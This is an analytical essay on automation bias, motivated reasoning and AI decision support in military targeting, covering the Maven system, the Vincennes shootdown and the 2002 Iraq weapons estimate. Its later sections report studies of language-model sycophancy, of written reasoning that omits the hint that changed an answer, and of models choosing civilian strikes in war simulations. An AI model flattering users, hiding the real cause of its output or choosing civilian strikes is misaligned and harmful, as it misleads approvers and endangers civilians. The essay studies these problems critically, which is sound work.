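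In the first experiment, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm and 11.9% when it came from consultants. About four in five instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. The second experiment, with 904 people, also found no clear difference between the two sources. These results count against the idea that people defer to advice just because a machine produced it. They do not rule out automation bias, meaning following a machine more than its accuracy warrants, because the researchers compared the algorithm with human experts and not with a correct answer. They also do not show algorithm aversion, since participants overrode the consultants just as readily. Participants may have found a written description more convincing than a number.

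The second experiment also tested whether ethnic stereotypes affected which advice people followed. For some participants the lowest-scoring teacher had a typical Dutch surname, and for others she was called El Amrani, a common name among Dutch citizens of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed the low-scoring teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.6% dismissed the one with the Dutch name. If the names made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time in the predicted direction and about 8% in either direction.

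Most of that gap came from the people who thought they were reading human advice. Among those told that consultants had produced the score, 12.9% dismissed El Amrani and 6.2% dismissed her Dutch-named counterpart. Among those told that an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had predicted that an algorithm would make the bias worse, partly because people may feel less responsible when a machine seems to be in charge, but they found no sign of this. They concluded that selective adherence occurs with both sources, because the difference between the sources could be due to chance. That is a reasonable reading of the statistics, but a gap of one percentage point is weak evidence that people adhere selectively to algorithms.

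The third experiment surveyed 1,345 Dutch civil servants in February 2021, just after the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority had used a learning algorithm that treated nationality as a risk factor when selecting benefit claims to check. Officials then examined the flagged claims by hand, and the country's data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations had discriminated. Many families, often with dual nationality, were falsely accused of fraud and had to repay large sums. The government resigned in January 2021.

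This time the pattern reversed, with 5.0% of civil servants of Dutch descent dismissing the low-scoring teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.3% dismissing the one with the Dutch name. Across the whole sample, participants also followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants, by 4.8% to 8.6%.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants alert to discrimination and wary of algorithms. There is some evidence for the wariness. A third of the participants cited the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm, and among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and the consultants was small enough to be due to chance. The ethnic reversal is harder to explain. The survey panel had links to the government, so participants may have guessed the study's purpose and tried to look fair.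 They may also have imagined having to defend their decision, and expecting to do so can change how people weigh evidence. Nobody had tested the same civil servants before the scandal, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

Professional experience can have a similar effect to a stereotype. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, asked 124 Dutch police officers where they would go to intercept suspects fleeing a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing. A mock AI system recommended one of two places. The researchers knew from interviews which place officers would favour, such as the one by the motorway after a robbery. On a seven-point scale, officers' trust in an unexplained recommendation averaged 5.26 when it matched their professional judgement and 4.73 when it did not. A short explanation made no significant difference. Officers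 who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it.

An officer who knows that robbers usually take the motorway has a reason to doubt a system that sends the patrol elsewhere. The experiment measured trust and choices but not accuracy. It therefore shows that prior beliefs affect how people receive advice, but not that the effect is too strong.

### Identifying aircraft

In the best-known experiments with a military task, people had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft by features such as wing and tail shape. In most rounds they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.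 The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a beginner's bubble: complete novices distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot come closer to the right level. The rates fit that account, but they include changes from wrong to right, so the peak is not necessarily a peak in error. The researchers also could not assign people a background in AI, and those who have one may differ in other ways. Participants who had got every practice aircraft wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those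 with perfect scores, which would be sensible if they knew their own ability.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's visible features against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right, where this mistake was impossible. The researchers also estimated the rates for only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, and found 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

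The difference may partly reflect skill rather than bias. Cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is nearly guessing can reasonably take the advice of a tested system, even if that advice turns out to be wrong. The adjustment for practice scores partly controls for skill, but five rounds give only a rough measure of it.

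Kahn and colleagues also reported that participants in both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concluded that whatever protected cadets from automation bias had not made them less averse to algorithms. The 45% figure is probably misleading. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer, so someone who was right from the start and kept that answer when the AI agreed could count as rejecting the advice. The published totals suggest that this happened. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, not only those in which the AI contradicted the participant. The advice was right only about half the time, so if the 45% were all real rejections, roughly nine in ten people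 who received correct advice refused it. It is much more likely that most of them had already identified the aircraft correctly.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the matched members of the public hardly responded to the description. The advice was right or wrong at random under either description, so the label carried no information about accuracy. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in a well-run organisation, where test results usually reflect accuracy. But because the cadets have learned to take test results seriously, an out-of-date accuracy figure on a briefing slide could also mislead them.

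The comparison between the groups has other limits. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets volunteered through an introductory course for a small amount of credit, and 45% of those invited completed the survey. Experienced officers in a command centre, working under orders and with lives at stake, might behave differently.

The experiment's main limit for studying motivated reasoning is that no participant had a reason to want an aircraft to be hostile. Participants may have liked seeing their first answer confirmed, but the researchers did not vary that or any other stake. A suitable experiment could give everyone the same advice but pay half the participants for each aircraft they identified as an enemy and the other half for each they identified as friendly. If the first group more readily accepted advice that an aircraft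 was an enemy, and the second more readily accepted advice that it was friendly, the payments would be the likely cause. The researchers would still need to check that participants believed their answers and were not giving them just for the money.

### Asking again until the answer fits

In these experiments, participants received one piece of advice and either accepted or rejected it. Staff with access to the software can also ask again after cropping the image differently, using a newer photograph or rewording the request. There are good reasons to do any of these, but it matters which answers staff choose to recheck.

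Suppose staff use the invented system described above. They report a site as military as soon as the system labels it "military", but if the label is "civilian", they run the system again, up to three times in all. Assume for simplicity that the errors in each run are independent. A civilian site has an 80% chance of being labelled "civilian" on each run, so its chance of getting that label all three times is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. The staff will therefore report 49% of civilian sites as military, although a single run mislabels only 20% of them.

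| Rule, applied to 1,000 sites | Military sites reported | Civilian sites reported | Chance that a reported site is military |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 630 | 60 | 91% |
| Up to three queries, report any "military" | 699 | 146 | 83% |
| Three queries, report the majority answer | 680 | 31 | 96% |

An approver who reads that the system identified a site as military, and who assumes that staff asked once, will put the probability at 91% when it is 83% overall. The probability is 91% if "military" came on the first run, 57% if it came on the second, after one "civilian" answer, and only 14% if it came on the third, after two. In all three cases, the target folder could truthfully state that the system had identified the site as military. The harm comes from stopping as soon as the wanted answer appears. Extra queries can improve reliability if staff take the majority of three answers instead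 of relying on a single query.

Real runs on the same site would not be fully independent. If a food warehouse has a roof like an arms depot's, the system may make the same mistake each time. Asking three times would then usually produce fewer extra false alarms than the example suggests, and taking the majority would help less. If the system always repeated its first answer, asking again would change nothing.

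An investigator could use real records to test whether staff check contrary advice harder than welcome advice of equal quality. The investigator would compare how often staff reran the system after each kind of answer, how long they spent checking it and how many other sources they consulted. Two answers are of equal quality if the images were equally recent and clear and the system had an equally good record with each kind of answer. In the invented example, a "civilian" answer deserves, if anything, more weight than a "military" one. The system is eight times as likely to answer "civilian" for a civilian site as for a military one, but only four and a half times as likely to answer "military" for a military site as for a civilian one.

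Checking one kind of answer more often than another does not prove motivated reasoning. The system is wrong 23% of the time when it answers "civilian" and 9% of the time when it answers "military", so an analyst who wanted only the truth would have good reason to recheck "civilian" answers more often. Contrary advice also slows people down even when they have little at stake. *What's the Difference?* cites an experiment in which people took longer over decisions when a peer's opinion frequently disagreed with the AI's. The consequences of error matter too. A unit that most fears bombing civilians should recheck "military" answers, while one that expects a rocket attack may have reason to recheck "civilian" ones.

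The most useful cases are those in which people expect one answer but want another. Suppose staff expect a site to be civilian, but headquarters badly wants it to be military. A "military" answer would then be both surprising and welcome. Staff who recheck surprising answers will run the analysis again, while staff who are looking for that answer will accept it.

Written or recorded discussions can serve the same purpose as a log of queries. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers in a US county discussing real families. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low risk scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score disagreed with their decision, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's past and lacked context, and they rarely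 changed their minds. Those criticisms may well have been right, but an algorithm that gives too much weight to old records also does so when its score agrees with the caseworkers' decision. The symmetry test would therefore check whether they raised the same objections to scores they agreed with.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, and flew towards the ship. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the airfield, and US intelligence had warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday. After learning of the possible threat, the captain had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

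The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes how the ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14. Soon after take-off, a crew member detected what seemed to be a military identification signal and announced an F-14. The signal may have come from another aircraft, because the operator had initially set the equipment's search area on the airfield and had to move it by hand to follow the airliner. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner accurately, and the captain received correct altitude reports until it was about 15 nautical miles away. A crew member then reported that it was descending, although it was climbing. Three others on watch believed the same, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached that belief independently. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after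 the first report of a descent.

The official record does not support Kahn and colleagues' use of the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They say that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its answer. But the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, William Crowe, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. The crew therefore had no machine identification to reject, though they did have accurate altitude readings and reported a trend that contradicted them. Crowe suggested that the Navy look at displaying "ascending" or "descending" beside a contact, which would have spared the crew from working out the trend under fire.

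Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The newspaper's *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* says the inquiry's report also rejected Iran's charge that the ship had shot down the airliner on purpose. Its editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* noted that at least one other US ship nearby had the same information and interpreted it correctly. Faulty data is therefore an unlikely explanation.

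Crowe thought the captain would probably have fired even without the false report that the aircraft was descending, because it was unidentified, had left a military airfield, was closing on a ship already in combat and had not answered warnings. He found no culpable conduct on board and placed the main responsibility on Iran.

The crew's expectations explain the inquiry's findings better than their desires do. Once someone had announced an F-14, the crew would have expected it to descend if it was attacking, but nothing in the findings suggests that they wanted it to be an attacker. The rules did make failing to stop an attack look worse than firing on a harmless aircraft. After an attack on the USS Stark the previous year, commanders had received new instructions stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. A crew can follow such a rule, and accept more false alarms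 because of it, without hoping that an approaching aircraft is hostile.

### The 2002 estimate of Iraqi weapons

Unlike the Vincennes crew, who had minutes to decide, US intelligence agencies had years to consider whether Iraq had kept its banned weapons. Their formal joint assessment, the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found neither weapons stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme.

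Analysts had often chosen between innocent and threatening readings of the same evidence. Most of the agencies thought the high-strength aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for uranium enrichment centrifuges. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were more probably for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau also dissented. When searches turned up little, many analysts took this as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. On that reasoning, no search result could lower the estimate that Iraq had weapons.

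The US Senate's intelligence committee reported in 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgements were overstated or not supported by the underlying intelligence. It blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, which led analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive and play down contrary evidence. It found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb agreed on that point in 2005, but added that analysts had worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage doubt about the accepted view.

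The commission found that analysts had in effect required proof that Iraq did not have active weapons programmes, when they should have required proof that it did. This is very close to failing the symmetry test. The commission also found a problem that resembles the repeated queries. Analysts believed that activity at suspected chemical weapons sites had increased, but they did not realise that the United States had been photographing those sites more often, which gave them more chances to see something suspicious.

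Analysts had good reason to start with a high estimate of the likelihood that Iraq had banned weapons. Intelligence agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq had deceived inspectors afterwards. The analysts' mistake was to use that history twice. They read an ambiguous shipment as suspicious because they already believed Iraq had the weapons, and then counted the shipment as new support for that belief.

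The findings about pressure do not rule out that analysts leaned, without noticing, towards an answer they knew the government expected. They could have done so and still truthfully said that nobody had made them change a judgement. The commission also had no mandate to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. In 2008 the Senate committee found that officials had publicly presented some of it as more certain than it was, but this finding concerns the officials' statements, not the analysts' reasoning.

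Comparing the American estimate with the views of other governments is a rough way to separate expectation from desire. French and German intelligence services also suspected that Iraq had kept some banned weapons, although their governments opposed the invasion. Because they did not have the same stake in that conclusion, their suspicion points towards a shared expectation. That expectation does not explain why the American estimate was so certain, or why the rocket specialists' reading of the tubes had so little influence.

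## When the system also writes the reasons

Analysts wrote the 2002 Iraq estimate themselves, so investigators could later ask them why they had read the aluminium tubes as centrifuge parts. Large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can now draft that kind of text in seconds, turning a folder of intelligence into a target summary, a proposed course of action or a paragraph on why a strike would be lawful. Kunda argues that people often give up a conclusion they want when they cannot build a plausible case for it. A language model weakens that restraint because it can supply a plausible case for almost any conclusion.

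### From a request to a rationale

Some of what language models do inside the Maven Smart System is public. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents. It describes one tool that lets users analyse documents they have uploaded and another that provides assistants that can use an organisation's own information. In a 2023 demonstration of features Palantir was planning, an analyst typed questions about the battlefield, and the system returned information and proposed courses of action. The analyst then used the same screen to proceed with the plan.

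These systems generally start by searching stored records for passages that resemble the user's request. The program combines a limited number of those passages with the request and standing instructions, such as a form with headings for military advantage, expected civilian harm and precautions. The language model then extends this text, called the prompt, one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, given everything before it, and the program picks one. The system produces a legal rationale the same way it produces a course of action, using different records and a different form.

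The search and the form both affect the draft. If a report of a clinic in the building is filed under an old street name, the search may miss it, and the draft won't mention the clinic. If the form has a heading for military advantage, the model will normally write something under it, even if the records contain little to support it. The model also usually picks each fragment of text partly by chance, so the same request can produce a different argument the next time.

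### Why the reasons can miss the cause

The language model that explains a recommendation often did not make it. The language models in Project Maven, for example, speed up the work around a decision but don't find targets in imagery, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview with Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven.

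Suppose an image-recognition system labels a warehouse a weapons store because its roof resembles those of depots in the training data. The warehouse makes the target list only because someone lowered the threshold for inclusion that morning. A language model that receives the label and the intelligence file, but no information about the roof match or the threshold change, may write that night deliveries and a guarded gate indicate military storage. The deliveries and the gate may be real, but they played no part in the selection. An approver who checks them will learn more about the warehouse but won't find out that its selection depended on the roof match and the lowered threshold.

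Fluent text can also hide weaknesses in the output it summarises. Military Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting system that in 2021 was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. A summary that called one of its identifications "high confidence" would have matched the system's rating but misled readers about how likely the identification was to be correct.

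Using one model to both recommend and explain only partly helps. If a user asks why it chose a target, the model generates text that plausibly follows from the conversation so far, which may not match the calculations that produced the choice. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning can affect the answer, because everything the model generates depends on the text before it, but it can still omit the factor that decided the answer.

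### The report of a legal justification for every strike

In March 2026, Military Times reported that Maven was using Anthropic's AI model Claude to rank targets in the Iran campaign, "drafting automated legal justifications for each strike". The article gave no source for this.

The Guardian's *Iran war heralds era of AI-powered bombing quicker than ‘speed of thought’* (2026) had made a weaker version of the claim on 3 March, three days into the campaign. It reported, also without a source, that Palantir's system "uses automated reasoning to evaluate legal grounds for a strike". Reports in three other outlets trace back to that sentence. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* and The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* credited the Guardian, and the Kurdish outlet Rudaw then cited The Week.

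The Military Times version goes further than the Guardian's. The Guardian reported that Palantir's system can evaluate the legal grounds for a strike, while Military Times reported that Claude drafted justifications for each strike. Military Times may have had its own source, but it named none. The Guardian's phrase "automated reasoning" might not refer to a language model, since computer scientists also use it for programs that apply fixed logical rules. Software that compares a target's location with a no-strike list could fit the Guardian's description.

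Other evidence neither confirms the claim nor rules it out. CSIS mentions only one legal task for Maven's language models, which concerns the rules on sharing intelligence with foreign partners, but Palantir says its list of capabilities is incomplete. Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role* reproduces an NPR transcript in which a reporter recounts being told that Claude could help with "everything short of sign-off" on a target. That could include legal paperwork, though the reporter did not mention any.

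*AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* (Baker, 2026) argues that language models had nothing to do with the targeting behind the Minab school strike. Manson, interviewed in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), had separate reporting that the US military was using Maven with Claude against Iran. Both can be right if the language model searched and summarised records while people and other software chose the targets.

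There is therefore good evidence that Claude was present in Maven during the campaign, and it plausibly helped prepare target files. The claim that it drafted a legal justification for every strike has not been established. A target folder with its drafting history could settle the question, as could testimony from a military lawyer who worked on the strikes.

### Agreeing with the user and leaving out the cause

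Any armed force that used a model this way would need to know how much the draft depends on the person asking. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's apparent view. An explanation is unfaithful when its stated reasons omit what changed the answer. A draft can have both faults, as when an analyst types that a site looks like an arms depot, the model agrees because the analyst typed it, and the rationale cites only the satellite images.

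In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots questions in mathematics and medicine, then challenged the answers with rebuttals that ranged from plain contradiction to arguments with citations. The models changed their answers to suit the user in 58% of cases. In 44% of all cases the change corrected a wrong answer, so the 58% figure overstates the danger. In 15% the model abandoned a correct answer, which is the closer parallel to working with an analyst who is sure of a mistaken identification.

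People may also prefer a model that agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became surer that they were in the right and rated the answers as better. If staff officers respond the same way, a military that chooses its software by user satisfaction could end up with the more sycophantic product.

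In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that acknowledged it, so the length and detail of a rationale don't show that it is complete.

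In a target file, the equivalent of the professor's note would be a line recording that headquarters believes the site is a weapons store. A model could base its conclusion on that line, then write three paragraphs about vehicle tracks to justify it. The experiment may exaggerate the problem for harder tasks, because a hint lets a model answer without solving the question, while a task with many steps forces it to write out more of its reasoning.

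People also leave out causes when they explain their choices. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) describes an experiment with nearly the same design. Participants who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent, but they gave other reasons, such as that their mother used it. Human-written rationales therefore can't be assumed to be faithful records, but this doesn't make machine-written ones safer, particularly when an approver treats them as a second opinion.

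None of these studies used military tasks, and the models they tested are at least a generation old. Newer models may do better or worse.

### What models chose in simulated wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured legal and moral risk in 90 simulated military crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The crises were set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each involved six unnamed countries, all played by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. Every turn, each country chose up to three actions from a menu of 30, which included strikes on five military targets, five dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, and five civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

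| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Llama 3.1 was clearly more likely than the other two to strike a civilian target at least once. The differences in dual-use strikes were small enough to be due to chance, and the region made little difference to civilian strikes.

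Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian target an expected death toll, averaged from three real attacks on that kind of target. The toll was 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The models chose more harmful strikes as the crises went on, with the average expected toll per strike on these targets rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

These results show that the models sometimes choose to strike a plainly civilian target, but they are weaker evidence of how often. With six countries, 14 turns and three actions each, a run contains up to 252 choices, so even Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes are about 1.4% of the maximum. A run also counts as a breach if any one of the six countries strikes a civilian target. Half the actions on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and no human players took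 the same test.

The benchmark also differs from the work of a targeting cell. The models acted as governments rather than advising an officer, so they had no user to agree with. Every target was correctly labelled, whereas an analyst's problem is usually that the label may be wrong. Drinkall collected the reasoning the models wrote before each choice but left its analysis to future research. Reading what they wrote before choosing a civilian target could help show whether they ignored the law, misapplied it or argued their way around it.

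Drinkall concludes that choosing a model amounts to choosing a level of legal and moral risk. That choice is still open for Maven. After a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude from their work for it. CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide models on classified networks, but does not specify which of them Maven will use.

### One file, two requests

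The wording of a request can matter a great deal. In an invented example, an analyst submits a file of five records on a walled depot with the request "confirm this is a valid target", then submits the same file with "list reasons this may not be a valid target".

| Record in the file | Answer to "confirm" | Answer to "list reasons" |
|---|---|---|
| Image from 14 months ago: lorries arriving at night | Fits a pattern of covert arms deliveries | Out of date, and food suppliers also deliver at night |
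| Intercepted call about "the delivery" at the depot | Corroborates military use | The caller is unidentified and names no goods |
| Lease in the name of a flour importer | Not mentioned | Suggests a civilian business |
| Last week's image: people queueing at the gate | Not mentioned | May be food distribution |
| Image-recognition label: "weapons storage" | Independent confirmation | May come from the same 14-month-old image |

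The reviewer learns most from the two records that the first answer omits. Someone who read only that answer would see three pieces of evidence supporting the same conclusion, with no sign that the file held anything else. The comparison also shows that the reviewer should next check whether the image-recognition label came from the old image. If it did, the file has one source where the first answer lists two, and a new photograph would help more than any further drafting.

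Comparing the two answers does not tell the reviewer whether the depot holds weapons, because a model asked for doubts could produce a similar list about a real arms depot. The contrast does not prove sycophancy either, since a model that lists objections when told to is following an instruction. To test for sycophancy, the reviewer would ask a neutral question, "Is this a valid target?", and change only a sentence giving the analyst's own opinion. The reviewer would need to run each version several times to separate the effect of the opinion from chance. The reviewer would still have to open the file, because a record that the search never retrieved will be missing from every answer.

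A hypothetical example shows why the two requests differ in value. Suppose 700 of 1,000 sites are military, as in the earlier examples, and "confirm" produces a favourable rationale for 98% of the military sites and 94% of the civilian ones. A favourable rationale raises the chance that a site is military from 70% to only 71%, however well it reads. Suppose the other request produces an objection tied to a specific record for 60% of civilian sites and 15% of military ones. Such an objection lowers the chance that a site is military from 70% to 37%, and its absence raises it to 83%. The real rates are unknown, but an armed force could estimate them by running both requests on old files for sites whose use it has since established.

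An investigator could also examine which requests staff made and which answers they kept. If an analyst asked for objections, received the one about the queue and filed only the confirmation, that is better evidence of motivated reasoning than a signed form could provide. But if the unit's template always begins with "confirm", the bias comes from the procedure, and the analyst may have wanted only the right answer.

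### A machine that looks for objections

The same technology could make weak justifications easier to catch. Kovite's example is the 2015 US strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed about 40 civilians. A crew member on the attacking aircraft asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. Someone on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. That reply assumed the crew were looking at the right compound, which was the point in question. Kovite argued that a machine would be unlikely to reason this circularly or to skip a reassessment when asked for one.

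Kovite was writing before today's language models, which can produce circular arguments. The point about reassessment holds up better. A model will search the file again as readily at the end of a night shift as at the start, and fear of annoying a superior won't deter it. Manson has noted that users can tell a model to check its answer before giving it, but that models tend to agree with the questioner.

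An automatic request for disqualifying evidence could help hurried staff. It would at least show the flour importer's lease to someone who had no time to look for it. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of Manson's book, an officer describes agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." Fewer people are also now in a position to object. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that a US Army corps using Maven in exercises matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell.

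False objections can also do harm. The Brennan Center warns that language models can make misleading analysis sound persuasive, and an unfounded doubt could lead a commander to spare a rocket crew about to fire on a town. If most objections are generic, staff will soon dismiss them all. Requiring each objection to cite a record would help. So would using one model to write the rationale and another to search for objections, although both can still make the same mistake if they work from the same incomplete records.

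Somebody also has to answer the objections. If 1,000 targets a day drew three objections each, and each objection took ten minutes to check, checking them all would take 500 hours a day, or more than 60 eight-hour shifts. A cell of 20 people could not keep up, so the commander would have to add staff, strike fewer targets or leave some objections unread.

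## What human approval can and cannot check

Armed forces often answer doubts about AI-assisted strikes by pointing to the person who approves them. In June 2026, Bloomberg asked the Pentagon about changes to US targeting doctrine, and an official replied that a human is "always in the loop" for critical decisions, according to Bloomberg's story, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That reply shows that a person takes part in the decision, but not what the person can check before approving it. Although the approver's name goes on file, the approval does not protect the people at the target if the approver can check nothing.

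### What a final decision has to include

Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole* (2026), by the defence analyst Khyati Singh, proposes three tests of real human control. Approvers must understand why the system recommended a target and what it cannot recognise, such as the difference between a fighter with a weapon and a civilian with a shovel. They must have enough time to make a legal assessment. They must be free to reject a recommendation, including one the system rates as almost certain.

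Singh's tests cover competence, time and the power to refuse, but an approver also needs independent information. Suppose the file holds only the system's label and the images it was based on. An expert with an hour to review the file could check whether the label fits the images, but could not discover that the building changed hands last month. Finding that out would take a newer photograph or a call to someone who knows the district.

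Reports that agree may also be less independent than they look. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes approving a mistaken engagement while leading US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Soldiers who already know the enemy is near may take any movement for the enemy's, so the later reports may have added less evidence than they seemed to.

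An approver's power to refuse depends on what they can do besides accept or reject. Someone who can only say yes or no, with a commander waiting, must either cancel the strike over a doubt or disregard it. The option to delay the strike and order another image makes it easier to act on a moderate doubt.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The best-known official wording on human judgement is in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", so the level can differ between a ship defending itself against a salvo of missiles and an aircraft attacking a house.

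This design rule does not require a person to approve each target. The directive permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. For these weapons, human judgement may come earlier, when a commander decides where and when to switch them on.

The directive covers only some decision-support software. It defines semi-autonomous weapons to include those that find possible targets, point them out to an operator or rank those already selected, as long as the operator chooses what to attack. But the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It therefore covers software inside a missile battery, but probably not a planning platform that recommends targets for whichever aircraft is free. A lawyer could argue that the platform is covered too, because the US military's dictionary counts equipment related to a weapon as part of a weapon system. Even then, the platform would be exempt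 as a semi-autonomous weapon from the strictest check, which requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier AI model in an autonomous weapon. The publicly known uses of such models in targeting (searching, summarising and planning) therefore seem to fall largely outside the directive.

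The directive's wording may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. In mid-August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version with no amendments. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) suggested that the update could bring a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

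According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, British policy similarly uses "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A US Senate defence bill would extend the directive's phrase to decision support by forbidding the use of AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not explain what that judgement would involve.

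The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 but has not published it. According to the passages quoted in NDTV's report, people currently initiate actions, but future systems may have AI initiate them "with human monitoring". If the person monitoring is overloaded and falls behind, strikes go ahead without review, whereas strikes that require human approval wait until someone approves them.

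### Fourteen minutes per target

Staffing and workload limit how much time approvers can spend on each target. Suppose a headquarters must decide on 1,000 targets in 24 hours and has 20 approvers, each working one 12-hour shift. Together they work 240 hours, or 14,400 minutes, which allows an average of 14.4 minutes per target if they do nothing else. Meals, briefings and handovers might take a quarter of that time.

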